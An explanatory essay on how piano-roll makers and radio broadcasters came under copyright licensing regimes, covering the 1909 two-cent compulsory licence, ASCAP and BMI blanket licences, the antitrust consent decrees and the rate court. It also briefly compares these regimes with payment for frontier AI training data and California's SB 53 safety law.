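# How Player Pianos, Radio, Cable Television and File Sharing Came Under Licensing Regimes, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

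## Background: the right to refuse and the right to be paid

A copyright licensing regime is a standing set of rules under which people who use songs, programmes or books pay those who own them. Several of the regimes in music and television grew out of disputes over new machines, which followed a similar course. A company sells a device or service that depends on existing works. Its lawyers argue that existing copyright law does not cover this use. The owners answer that the company makes money from their work without paying for it. Some years later, that company or a successor in the same trade pays under agreed rules. Makers of player-piano rolls went through this in the 1900s, radio stations from the 1920s, cable television systems in the 1960s and 1970s, and online music services after the file-sharing lawsuits of around 2000.

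*Copyright Office Seeks Comments on Compulsory Copyright License for Generative AI* (2024), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the exchange behind one common kind of settlement, in which Congress itself grants the licence. The owners get recognition that the new use falls within their rights and must be paid for. The company keeps its access to the works without having to negotiate with each owner, but it can no longer maintain that it owes nothing. Copyright normally includes both a right to refuse and a right to be paid, and owners in these settlements were left with only the right to be paid.

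### What a copyright owner controls

A recorded song usually contains two separate copyrighted works, the composition and the sound recording. The composition is the music and any lyrics. A songwriter normally writes it and often shares the rights with a music publisher. The sound recording is one performance of the composition, captured on a disc or in a file, and its owner is often a record company. Different people commonly own and license the two works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*, so a company that wants to stream a track may have to deal with two sets of owners.

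Each owner holds several rights, of which two matter most here. The right to copy covers pressing a record or saving a file. Someone who copies a composition this way pays the songwriter and publisher a mechanical royalty. The public performance right covers playing or transmitting a work to the public, as a concert hall, a broadcaster or a streaming service does. In the United States, the performance right in a recording covers only digital audio transmissions, so an ordinary AM or FM station needs permission to broadcast the composition but not the recording.

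Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal exception infringes the copyright. The main American exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission or payment. Courts decide fair use case by case, so a company with a new machine often cannot know in advance whether its use qualifies.

A copyright owner who sues can ask for an injunction, which is a court order to stop, and for money damages. *Chapter 5* of the federal Copyright Act, published by the U.S. Copyright Office, lets the owner claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or choose "statutory damages" instead, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and a court may award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. A service that infringed 10,000 separately copyrighted songs would owe $7.5 million at the ordinary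 minimum, and could owe $1.5 billion if a court found wilful infringement and awarded the maximum. A company facing that range has a strong reason to settle even when it thinks it will probably win.

### Property rules and liability rules

Injunctions and damages correspond to two ways the law can protect almost anything a person owns. The standard account is Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who holds the right but leaves its value to the parties. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or use the thing by paying a price set by a court or agency, even if the holder would have demanded more.

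An owner can have the right to refuse some people but only the right to be paid by others. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, but cannot refuse a government that takes the house for a road and pays compensation. Similarly, American songwriters can refuse a film-maker who wants a song for a soundtrack, but once they have allowed a first recording of the song, they generally cannot refuse another band that wants to record it and pays the rate set by law.

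The economic reason for sometimes letting people take things without the owner's consent is that bargaining can fail even when everyone would gain from a deal. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners, each of whom values his parcel at $8,000. A nearby town of 100,000 people wants the whole tract for a park, and each resident would pay $100 on average. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so both sides could gain from a sale. But each owner can guess that the town would pay more than $8 million, and has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. If enough owners demand more than $10,000, the total passes $10 million and there is no park. Residents can also block the deal by pretending not to want a park, hoping their neighbours will pay. If a court instead fixed the price at $9,000 a parcel, each owner would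 gain $1,000 and the town would gain $1 million.

However, the court may set the wrong price. If an owner says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, he may be bluffing or he may be attached to the place, and nobody else can tell which. Public bodies therefore pay an "objective" value, knowing that some people will receive too little. Music publishers make a similar complaint. According to Arnold & Porter, the National Music Publishers' Association told the Copyright Office that compulsory licensing takes away owners' ability to choose their business partners and decide how much they are paid.

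Later scholars have disputed how much the initial choice of rule matters. The law professor Robert Merges argued in 1996 that owners with a full right to refuse can contract it away, and do so when it is profitable, by setting up organisations that license everyone at standard rates. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, observed that this convinced many readers that property rules (a right to refuse) were superior to liability rules (a right only to be paid), because parties seemed able to bargain their way out of the first but not the second. Lemley then showed that they can bargain out of liability rules too. Kristelia García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* adds cases in which copyright owners whose works anyone could already use at a rate set by law struck private deals that gave them more control than the statute did. These findings suggest that the legal rule is often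 a starting point for negotiation, which shapes the deal even where nobody ends up relying on the rule, because it fixes what each side gets if talks fail.

A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objects to García's article on the grounds that bargaining costs are the wrong test and lawmakers should choose mainly by the effect on people's incentives to invest beforehand. The objection is strongest for works not yet written, since a low rate set by law might discourage someone from writing them, and weaker for songs already in the catalogue.

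### Between full control and free use

Most real regimes fall between an owner's veto and free copying. A compulsory licence, also called a statutory licence, is permission granted by law to use a work on set terms, whether or not its owner agrees. An act, or a public body working under one, sets the price, known as the statutory rate. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes these licences as legislative compromises, in which Congress has in the past extended owners' rights to a new use and limited the new right at the same time. The Office is wary of them because disputes over rates can take years and consume large legal fees, and because an industry that has built its practices around a compulsory licence resists its removal.

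A collecting society reaches a similar result by agreement. It licenses the works of many owners together, collects the fees and divides them among the owners. It typically also monitors who uses which works and when, according to *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The society's usual product is a blanket licence, which covers every work in its catalogue for one fee. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), a case about two American societies, ASCAP and BMI, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that this fee is ordinarily a flat sum or a percentage of the user's revenue, and does not directly depend on how much music the user plays.

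Owners consent to collective administration when they join a collecting society, but afterwards they do not approve each station that plays their songs. The legal scholar Jens Schovsbo argues in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright* that collective administration therefore moves copyright from property rules towards liability rules. A licence can be both blanket, meaning that it covers many works, and compulsory, meaning that owners cannot keep out of it. Congress has combined the two, as it did for cable television in 1976.

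Some European countries use a hybrid, the extended collective licence. A society that represents a substantial number of owners in a field can license the works of every owner in that field, including those who never joined, unless they withdraw. The society and users still negotiate the price. An opt-out rule without a society protects owners less, because anyone may use a work for free unless its owner has objected.

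A levy is a charge on devices, services or revenue that goes into a fund for rightsholders, without anyone licensing a particular use. The familiar example is a small charge added to the price of a blank cassette, which buyers pay whether they copy an album or record their own children.

| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Yes, for each use | Owner and user |
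| Blanket licence from a voluntary society | Yes, by staying out of the society | Society and user, or in some systems a court if they disagree |
| Extended collective licence | Yes, by opting out | Society and user |
| Compulsory licence | No | A statute or public body |
| Levy | No | Usually a statute or public body |
| Fair use | No | Nobody, since the use is free |

### What it costs to ask

The arrangements in the middle rows are attractive because they require far fewer agreements. Suppose that 1,000 radio stations each want to be free to play any of 10,000 songs, and that every song has a different owner. If each station must clear each song, the industry needs 1,000 × 10,000 agreements, or 10 million. If one society issues blanket licences for all the songs, the industry needs 1,000 licences for the stations and 10,000 membership agreements for the owners, for a total of 11,000.

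If each agreement takes $50 of somebody's time, individual clearance costs $500 million. Going through the society costs $550,000, plus whatever the society spends finding out what the stations played and dividing the money. Nobody would spend the $500 million, because a station that would pay $5 to play a song a few times a year will not spend $50 arranging to do so. It will drop the song or play it without permission, and the songwriter will earn nothing either way.

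Composers founded ASCAP in 1914 mainly because they could not negotiate separately with everyone who performed their music. The U.S. Supreme Court later said that a blanket licence avoids thousands of individual negotiations, which it called "a virtual impossibility". The justices were less sure that national television networks needed one, because networks are few and large, and the trial court had found that CBS could obtain licences directly from composers. The strength of the case for collective licensing depends on how many parties there are on each side and how much each transaction is worth.

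The radio stations' problem also differs from the town's. The town needs every parcel, so a few stubborn owners can block the park, whereas a station can do without any one song but would have to make too many separate deals. A society replaces those deals with a single license, but it also gains the kind of blocking power the stubborn owners had, because it controls the whole catalogue and hardly any station can do without that. For this reason, public authorities have often supervised societies' fees.

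### Two questions about frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the safety of such models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it can reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text, images, sound or code. Developers copy works to assemble and use that collection.

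Two disputes follow from this. The first is whether a developer should pay for the works it trains on and, if so, whether the owners of those works may refuse. It closely resembles the older disputes, although the two sides differ greatly in number. Developers are few, like the television networks, but the venture capital firm a16z told the U.S. Copyright Office that training draws on billions of pieces of text from millions of websites.

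The other is who decides whether a dangerous system may be built or released. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "catastrophic risk" in part as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Payment for training material has no bearing on that risk, since a company could license every book it trains on and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

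The people who stand to lose also differ. In the copyright dispute they are the owners, and money can make up for much of their loss. A catastrophe would mostly harm bystanders who had no part in any negotiation. Calabresi and Melamed have a third category for such cases, inalienability, under which the state forbids a transaction even between a willing buyer and seller. Their example is a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours are too many to band together and pay him not to. The state could charge the polluter for their losses, but if the charge would plainly be more than any polluter would pay, it is cheaper to forbid the sale than to set up a system to calculate the charge. Calabresi and Melamed also justify a ban when nobody can value the harm in an acceptably objective way. They were thinking mainly of moral objections, such as the objection to selling a kidney, but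 they allowed that other harms might be as hard to price.

A small chance of a very large number of deaths is a plausible candidate on either ground, but how plausible depends on estimates of the danger, and experts' estimates differ widely. California's legislators did not impose a ban. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a news organisation, large frontier developers must write, implement and publish their own safety frameworks.

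## A price fixed by statute: player-piano rolls

Since 1909, American law has let performers record a song that someone else has already recorded, at a price set by statute. Congress adopted this rule after a fight over player pianos, which play music from a roll of perforated paper. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908) describes how they work. The roll passes over a bar with a row of air ducts. The paper seals each duct until a hole comes over it and lets in air, and the air pressure works a device that sounds a note. A hole's position across the paper therefore determines which note sounds, and its position along the paper determines when.

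To make a roll, an arranger read the sheet music and marked the position and size of each hole on paper. A worker cut the holes by hand. The factory used the corrected sheet as a stencil for a master, from which a machine perforated the copies for sale. A manufacturer could also copy a rival's roll, or have a pianist play an instrument that punched the holes automatically. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos in use, and factories made 1 million to 1.5 million rolls.

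The Apollo Company sold rolls of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", two songs by Adam Geibel. White-Smith, the publisher that owned the copyrights, sued. Its lawyer argued that a composition is an order of notes, whatever the medium, and that Apollo's witnesses admitted copying that order. Apollo's lawyers answered that copyright covered only what Congress had written into the statute, and that Congress had protected legible scores.

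The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. Justice Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most testimony was that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, so he treated the roll as part of a machine. Other parts of the statute supported his definition. Owners had to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and put a copyright notice on a visible part of each one, which suits printed scores. Congress had also amended the law repeatedly without overriding earlier decisions that favoured roll makers.

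Day conceded that manufacturers might be using songs without paying for them, but he thought this was a problem for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the result only because so many earlier decisions supported it. He wrote that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduces a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy, and that if the statute was too narrow, Congress ought to widen it unless there was a separate policy reason not to.

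Lind and Holz (2026), in *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, argue that courts of this period mistook rolls and records for mere machinery, although they embodied human expression. That criticism of the result is fair and close to Holmes's own view, but Day was interpreting a statute about sheets of paper, and he left Congress free to change it. The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) told phonograph companies that the ruling was also of great importance to them, although their trade had paid no attention when the suit began.

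### Aeolian's contracts

The Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos and a rival of Apollo, had paid for White-Smith's lawsuit. One of Aeolian's predecessors had paid a songwriter to use a song on a roll as early as 1882, when no court had required it. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), Aeolian signed contracts with many of the major music publishers in 1902 for the right to put their songs on rolls, if a court found that such a right existed. It also agreed to fund a test case, and had reportedly spent $50,000 on legal fees by the time Congress took up the subject in 1906.

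*The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* (House Committee on Patents, 1909) describes the terms of the contracts, which more than 80 publishers had signed. Each contract lasted at least 35 years and covered all the music the publisher controlled or might later acquire. A second set of contracts would take effect if Congress, rather than a court, created the right. Aeolian had therefore arranged to benefit from either a court victory or a new law. A law that let publishers refuse permission outright would have let Aeolian keep those songs from every other roll maker.

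Aeolian's competitors made this argument at congressional hearings in June 1906. John J. O'Connell, who represented several New York manufacturers, said they did not object to paying composers as long as every manufacturer that paid could use the music. The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained at the same hearings that the companies were using their work without paying a cent.

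It is uncertain how much of the market Aeolian could have closed. The National Music Publishers' Association (2014), in comments to the Copyright Office, quotes the writer Russell Sanjek's figures. The 87 publishers in Aeolian's plan owned 381,598 compositions, and 117 firms outside it controlled 503,597. Aeolian would have had about 43% of the total, though the count does not show which firms owned the hits. The lawyer Nathan Burkan, in a pamphlet written at Aeolian's request, pointed out that the contracts did not cover all popular music and excluded sound recordings. White-Smith's treasurer called the danger greatly exaggerated, but his firm had an obvious interest in the matter.

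The committee first planned to give composers complete control over mechanical reproduction. It changed its mind when the hearings persuaded it that this would probably create a "mechanical-music trust", because one company might buy up the most popular songs and use them to monopolise the machines. The committee had also seen a contract between a large Milan company, Fonotipia, and a Berlin publisher, which it regarded as a step towards an international trust. A trust might also hurt composers, because it would leave them with a single customer.

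The committee was less worried about free copying, which was already legal in the United States and which Austria and England had recently allowed by statute. It thought free copying was unfair to composers, but a royalty would fix that without giving anyone the power to shut out competitors.

### How Congress arrived at two cents

The law professor Harry Henn reconstructed the bargaining in a 1956 study, which appears in the Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). After the Supreme Court ruled, Senator Smoot, chairman of the Senate patents committee, suggested that the interested groups try to agree on a bill. Representatives of the songwriters, the piano manufacturers and the phonograph companies all accepted a royalty system open to everyone. They also accepted a flat rate of two cents, except that the phonograph companies thought it too high for cheap records.

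Congressmen proposed several other formulas. One bill set a royalty of 10% of the retail price for rolls and two cents for records. Another charged one cent for small discs and short cylinders. Some bills would have required manufacturers to buy royalty stamps from the copyright owner, paste one on each roll or record and cancel it with their initials. In January 1909 a bill proposed 5% of what the manufacturer received. The final bill returned to two cents, which people then considered equal to 5% of the manufacturer's price, and this implies that the price was typically 40 cents.

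### The 1909 licence, step by step

The licence is in section 1(e) of the U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909). The Act took effect on 1 July 1909 and gave the owner of a composition a new exclusive right over rolls, records and other mechanical reproductions. The right covered only music published and copyrighted after that date, so manufacturers could keep using older songs for free.

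The copyright owner controlled the first recording and could refuse to allow any rolls or records of a song for as long as the copyright lasted. But once the owner had made, permitted or "knowingly acquiesced" in a mechanical reproduction, anyone else could make "similar use" of the song. The owner then also had to file a notice with the Copyright Office, and could not win an infringement suit without having filed it.

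A later manufacturer who wanted to rely on the licence sent the owner a notice by registered mail, with a duplicate to the Copyright Office. The owner could not refuse it. The manufacturer then owed two cents for each roll or record made, payable by the 20th of the following month. The owner could also require a sworn report of the month's production by the same date. A company that pressed 10,000 records of one song in May owed $200 on 20 June, whether it priced them at 35 cents or a dollar each, and even if it had sold none.

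A manufacturer who ignored a written demand for 30 days risked paying, in addition to the sum due, the owner's legal costs and up to three times the royalty. A manufacturer who never sent the notice risked a similar extra award and a temporary injunction until he paid. Otherwise, as Henn explains, the owner of a song already on the market could recover only the royalty, not the infringer's profits or his own losses. The first recording thus moved a song from a property rule to a liability rule.

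The two cents covered making a roll or record, but not playing it in public for profit, and all of it went to the owner of the composition. Recordings had no federal copyright until 1972, according to Rosenblatt and Singer in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up*. Until then, federal copyright law let a company duplicate a competitor's record and pay only the owner of the composition.

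### What two cents was worth

The Act contained no means of adjusting the rate, and the price remained two cents until 1978, when the Copyright Act of 1976 replaced the old law. Brigham Young University's *Copyright Act of 1909* (1909) summarises the old law's history.

In 1977, the last full year of the two-cent rate, two cents had the buying power of about a third of a cent in 1913 (2 × 9.9 ÷ 60.6). To keep pace with prices over that period, the rate would have had to rise to about 12.2 cents (2 × 60.6 ÷ 9.9). These calculations use the annual averages in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, which are 9.9 for 1913 and 60.6 for 1977. They leave out the rate's first years because the official price series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2021), begins in 1913.

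| Year | Price index | Value of two cents, in 1913 cents | Rate that would match two cents in 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 cents |
| 1920 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 cents |
| 1933 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 cents |
| 1956 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 5.5 cents |
| 1977 | 60.6 | 0.3 | 12.2 cents |

Inflation halved the royalty's value by 1920. Falling prices restored part of it during the Depression, but later inflation eroded it again, and by 1977 the royalty had lost about 84% of its 1913 value. A 5% royalty would have followed the price of records, which does not necessarily move with prices in general.

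Publishers' total income did not necessarily fall with the royalty per copy, because they were collecting it on many more copies. The president of Edison's National Phonograph Company counted about 92 million records made or sold over the two decades before the Act. Americans bought roughly 200 million in 1954 alone. But a songwriter with one modest hit gained nothing from the industry's growth.

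### A ceiling on private deals

Few record companies used the licence itself. In the 1950s, according to Henn, they usually tried to negotiate with the publisher and used the statute only as a last resort. Even so, the two-cent statutory rate limited what they paid. If a publisher asked three cents for a song already on the market, the record company could decline, post its notice and pay two. Publishers therefore could not expect more than two cents, though they could accept less.

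Many did accept less. One standard licence from the publishers' trade association charged lower rates on cheaper records, and the full two cents only on 78 rpm discs priced above 60 cents and long-playing records priced above $3. It also charged only for records that the company had both made and sold. Under the association's standard licences, companies reported every quarter, instead of every month as the Act required, and did not have to send the statutory notice.

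The ceiling affected even the first recording, which the owner could still refuse to license. A publisher could not sell exclusive rights, because competitors could issue their own versions within days of a song's success. A record company therefore had little reason to pay extra to record a song first. Henn reports that the first company sometimes paid less than the usual rate, as a concession for trying an untested song.

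The statutory rate was still a ceiling in practice after the two-cent rate ended and a public board began setting it. *Reconsidering Compulsory Copyright Licensing* (Victor, 2019) quotes a 2015 Copyright Office report that describes the rate this way.

### Songwriters' pay and new record makers

Songwriters and publishers have long objected that the licence held down their pay. The National Music Publishers' Association calls it a form of government price control, and argues that Congress should have acted against Aeolian directly instead of limiting the rights of every publisher, including the 117 that had not joined Aeolian's plan. The association adds that Aeolian gained from the Act, which let it pay two cents when it had promised publishers 10%. On a manufacturer's price of 40 cents, 10% would have been four cents. But Aeolian had offered that royalty for exclusive rights, which are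 worth more than a licence open to all competitors. The figure therefore probably overstates what publishers could have earned in a competitive market.

The association also quotes Marybeth Peters, who recommended repeal in 2005 as head of the Copyright Office. She argued that nobody could claim the market for these rights had failed, because Congress had regulated it from the moment the rights existed. The association's evidence that a market would work includes digital sampling, where musicians who want to reuse part of a record hire clearance companies to find the owners and negotiate a price.

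The statutory rate was only one reason songwriters were paid little. Publishers collected the two cents and split it with songwriters under private contracts. According to Henn, composers' contracts before 1932 often guaranteed only half a cent to one cent a record. The songwriters' association then negotiated standard terms that gave songwriters a third of the publisher's receipts, and half from 1939. On a two-cent royalty, the 1939 change raised the songwriter's share from two-thirds of a cent to one cent a record.

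Victor defends the licence, arguing that limiting payments to copyright owners let new ways of reaching listeners develop, first the player piano and the phonograph and later digital radio. He thinks a regulator need not copy the free-market price, because copyright is also meant to give the public access to music. The record industry of the 1950s partly supports his view. The United States then had about 1,000 recording companies, societies and producers, and any of them could record a current hit without permission from a larger competitor or its publishing affiliate. But the seven largest firms made 85% of sales in 1954, so access to songs was not enough to turn small firms into large ones.

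Victor's argument supports the licence better than it supports freezing the rate for 69 years. The House committee wanted composers to receive an "adequate return", and most of the industry's negotiators had accepted two cents as reasonable, so Congress does not seem to have intended the deep discount that inflation later produced. If Congress had raised the rate in line with prices, every song would still have been open to new companies, at a real cost no higher than what roll and record makers paid in 1913.

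## Blanket licences and station permits: radio

Federal law had given composers a separate right to control public performances for profit since 1897, so the two cents that a record company paid under the 1909 Act did not cover playing the song in public. Individual composers had trouble using this right because they could not negotiate with every business that performed music and, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the CBS case, could not detect the ones that had not paid.

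Radio stations, which began scheduled broadcasts in 1920, became some of the largest users of that right. Unlike roll makers, they also needed a government licence to operate, so radio came under two regimes. A station that pays a reasonable fee can play almost any song, but a federal agency can refuse it use of the airwaves however much it offers to pay.

### From a restaurant to a radio station

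Victor Herbert, who had complained to Congress about roll makers in 1906, helped found the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914. According to the founding legend, as retold in *Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004), Herbert was dining at Shanley's, a New York restaurant, when the orchestra began playing his song "Sweethearts". The proprietor told him that he owed nothing, because diners paid no admission and the performance was therefore not for profit. ASCAP began with 170 composers and authors and 22 publishers, and Shanley's was its first target.

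The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Herbert v. Shanley Co* (1917). Nathan Burkan, who had written Aeolian's pamphlet a decade earlier, argued for Herbert. The restaurant's lawyers answered that "Sweethearts" might have driven away more diners than it attracted. Justice Holmes thought this irrelevant because diners paid one price for the food and the surroundings together. "If music did not pay it would be given up," he wrote, and he held that playing it for the purpose of profit was enough.

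Broadcasters soon made a similar argument. Station WLW in Cincinnati belonged to a radio equipment maker that charged listeners nothing and used the programmes to advertise its products. A music publisher sued the company for broadcasting the song "Dreamy Melody". In 1924 the trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that a broadcast was not a public performance for profit, and Radio Digest's *Court Gives Right to Use Music Free* celebrated the ruling as a victory for stations. The magazine had also argued that stations were doing publishers a favour, and it reported that a Denver company's sheet-music sales had risen greatly after a local station broadcast its songs.

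The victory lasted about a year, until the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co.* (1925) that a performance is no less public because each listener hears it alone at home. The court reasoned that the artist was addressing a large audience he could not see, and it counted advertising as a commercial purpose. Judge Mack acknowledged that Congress was not thinking of radio in 1909. But courts had already treated photographs as copies of engravings under statutes older than photography, and he thought they could apply the 1909 Act to radio until Congress decided otherwise.

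*Remick* is easier to reconcile with the Supreme Court's piano-roll decision than Wu's view of them as opposites suggests. The earlier decision depended on the word "copy", which the justices tied to legible scores, and nothing in the words "perform publicly" required an audience in one room. The decisions did have opposite effects on bargaining. After the piano-roll decision, publishers had to ask Congress for a right, and they got one with a compulsory licence attached, whereas after *Remick* the broadcasters needed help from Congress.

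### How a blanket licence works

Songwriters and publishers who join ASCAP authorise it to license public performances of their works. By 1979, ASCAP had 22,000 members and three million compositions, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Its main rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), had another million compositions. Almost every copyrighted American composition was in one catalogue or the other, so most broadcasters held both licences.

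A disc jockey at a station with a blanket licence can choose any song in the catalogue a minute before playing it, and the station need not worry that the song's owner will sue. If the fee is 2% of revenue, a station with annual revenue of $5 million owes $100,000, whether it plays 50,000 songs that year or 100,000.

The society must then find out whom to pay. ASCAP surveys what stations broadcast, and under some licences it can require them to keep logs giving the date, the title and the writer, publisher or performer. If a society collects $10 million, spends $1 million on administration and counts nine million plays of equal weight, each play earns $1, and a song with 20,000 plays earns $20,000 for its writer and publisher. ASCAP's actual schedule gives some uses more weight than others. In either case, an extra play of one song costs the station nothing and reduces the other songwriters'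 shares.

### Broadcasters against ASCAP

ASCAP first offered stations licences free or at very low prices, but many refused them. In April 1923, 54 broadcasters met at a Chicago hotel and founded the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). Its first priority was to exempt radio from the copyright statute, and within a year it had a bill in the Senate to do so, but the bill died. Meanwhile, the courts were siding with ASCAP, and by 1931 most stations had begun to pay.

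The NAB then supported a bill in the mid-1930s to abolish statutory damages, which would have let a station ignore ASCAP at little risk. This bill also failed. Broadcasters had bills against ASCAP introduced in 35 state legislatures, by Wu's count, and ten states passed them, though federal courts initially blocked enforcement. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against ASCAP in 1934 but let it lapse after two weeks of trial.

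The broadcasters finally succeeded by securing a supply of other music. In 1939 they founded BMI, a collecting society that they owned. ASCAP was proposing new terms that the broadcasters expected would roughly double their payments. When the old licences ran out at the end of 1940, the networks and most other stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs, and the networks kept them off the air until late October 1941.

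ASCAP had made this possible by admitting only composers with at least five hits, which kept out many writers of country music and rhythm and blues. Stations could play these writers' songs through BMI, along with old songs whose copyright had expired. Some stations reported that listeners praised the new music, but an ASCAP lawyer recalled in 1954 that the boycott had made a radio set much less valuable to people who enjoyed the best popular songs.

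A single station could not have held out for long, because its competitors would have kept playing the hits. The broadcasters succeeded by acting together, as the composers had in 1914, and ASCAP settled for less than it had first demanded.

### The consent decrees and the rate court

The Justice Department sued ASCAP again during the boycott, in February 1941. According to the department's later summary, the complaint alleged that ASCAP's members had agreed not to compete with one another and had given ASCAP the exclusive right to license their works. Within a week ASCAP accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a government lawsuit on agreed terms. The court rewrote the decree in 1950, after cinema owners had won an antitrust case of their own, and again in 2001. BMI has a separate decree.

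The current text is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Second Amended Final Judgment* (2001). ASCAP must license its whole catalogue to anyone who asks in writing, unless the applicant indisputably owes it money. It must charge similar users similar fees, and no licence may last more than five years. Members must remain free to license their songs directly, so a station that dislikes ASCAP's price can go to the composer instead. Next TV's *ASCAP Settles Justice Complaint* reports that ASCAP agreed to pay $1.75 million after breaking this rule by signing about 150 contracts that made it the exclusive agent for songwriters and publishers.

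A broadcaster that uses little music can ask for a per-programme licence, which charges only for programmes containing ASCAP songs. The price must be set so that a typical station in the group would pay about the same as for a blanket licence. If a blanket licence costs $100,000 and the typical station has 80 programmes with ASCAP music, the price is $1,250 a programme. A news station with 20 such programmes would pay $25,000, plus an administrative charge. But a user cannot insist on a licence for selected songs only. Around 1970 the television network NBC asked for a licence to the 2,217 ASCAP compositions its variety shows used most, and the court held that ASCAP did not have to license part of its catalogue.

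The 1950 decree also made the federal court in New York a rate court, which sets the fee when ASCAP and a user cannot agree. When a station applies for a licence, ASCAP quotes a fee. If they have not agreed after 60 days, the station may ask the court to set a reasonable fee. If the station has not applied to the court within 90 days of the quotation, ASCAP may do so. The station can play the music while the fee is undecided. Either side may ask for an interim fee, which the court must set within 90 days, normally based on the station's previous licence or the licences of similar stations.

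At trial, ASCAP must prove that the fee it proposed is reasonable. If it fails, the judge sets a fee based on all the evidence, and the station owes that amount from 1 March. ASCAP must then offer comparable terms to similar stations that ask later. When ASCAP starts licensing a new industry, fees negotiated in the first five years do not count as evidence of a reasonable final fee, presumably because early customers may agree to a bad price before anyone knows what the music is worth to them.

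Wu points out that this is a liability rule in practice, although Congress never passed a compulsory licence for radio. It has two advantages over Congress's licence for piano rolls. Songwriters choose whether to join ASCAP, and those who stay out keep the right to refuse. The fee is also a percentage of revenue, so it rises with the industry's income, and either side can reopen the rate when a licence expires, whereas the piano-roll royalty stayed at two cents for 69 years.

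In the court's first quarter-century, the parties settled every case before a ruling, though the threat of one probably influenced the settlements. Later disputes did reach rulings, including the 2008 *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, which followed a full hearing on blanket-licence fees. BMI's decree had no rate court until 1994. ASCAP (2019) asked the Justice Department to modernise what it called a "World War II–era" decree, but the department ended its review in 2021 without changing it.

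### Is a blanket licence price-fixing?

A blanket licence sets a single price for the work of thousands of songwriters who might otherwise have competed. CBS, which had taken blanket licences for its television network since the late 1940s, sued ASCAP and BMI, arguing that this was price-fixing. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing among competitors as illegal without asking whether it did any harm, and a federal appeals court put the networks' blanket licences in that category.

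In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice White wrote that the licence combines sales, monitoring and enforcement, which would be very expensive for composers to do separately. It also gives the buyer immediate use of millions of songs, a product that no composer could sell alone, and somebody has to set its price. Members could still license their songs individually, so CBS had a real choice. White also gave weight to the government's supervision of ASCAP and to the blanket licences that Congress itself had recently created.

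The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the licence was lawful by weighing its benefits against any damage to competition. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the trial had already shown that damage. He argued that once a network has paid for every song, it saves nothing by choosing a cheaper one, so composers have no reason to compete on price. But in 1980 the appeals court ruled for ASCAP and BMI, because CBS could have dealt with composers directly.

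The ruling therefore gives the most support to a society whose members can still license their works themselves and whose fees a court can review, and less to one that is the only seller of licences.

### The missing royalty for recordings

American AM and FM stations pay for compositions through ASCAP and BMI, but they still pay record companies and performers nothing for recordings. This mattered less in the 1920s, when most music on the radio was live. By 1940 stations were playing records regularly, and a federal appeals court held that a station that had bought a record could broadcast it without anyone's permission.

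Rosenblatt and Singer trace how Congress kept broadcast radio exempt from paying for recordings. When it gave recordings federal copyright in 1971, record companies were mainly worried about bootleg albums, and broadcasters softened their opposition once the bill covered copying but not airplay. A 1995 act added a performance right for digital services only, so internet radio pays for recordings. The few other countries without a general right to payment for airplay include Iran, North Korea and Rwanda.

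Broadcasters have long argued that airplay is free advertising for records, as they once argued it was for sheet music. Rosenblatt and Singer think geography explains more. For decades, federal rules allowed one company to own no more than seven stations nationwide and one in any market. Even after Congress lifted the national cap in 1996, the four largest chains ended up owning less than a fifth of some 15,000 stations. Most stations belong to small or medium-sized businesses across the country, so nearly every member of Congress hears from local owners. The record industry, by contrast, is concentrated in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida.

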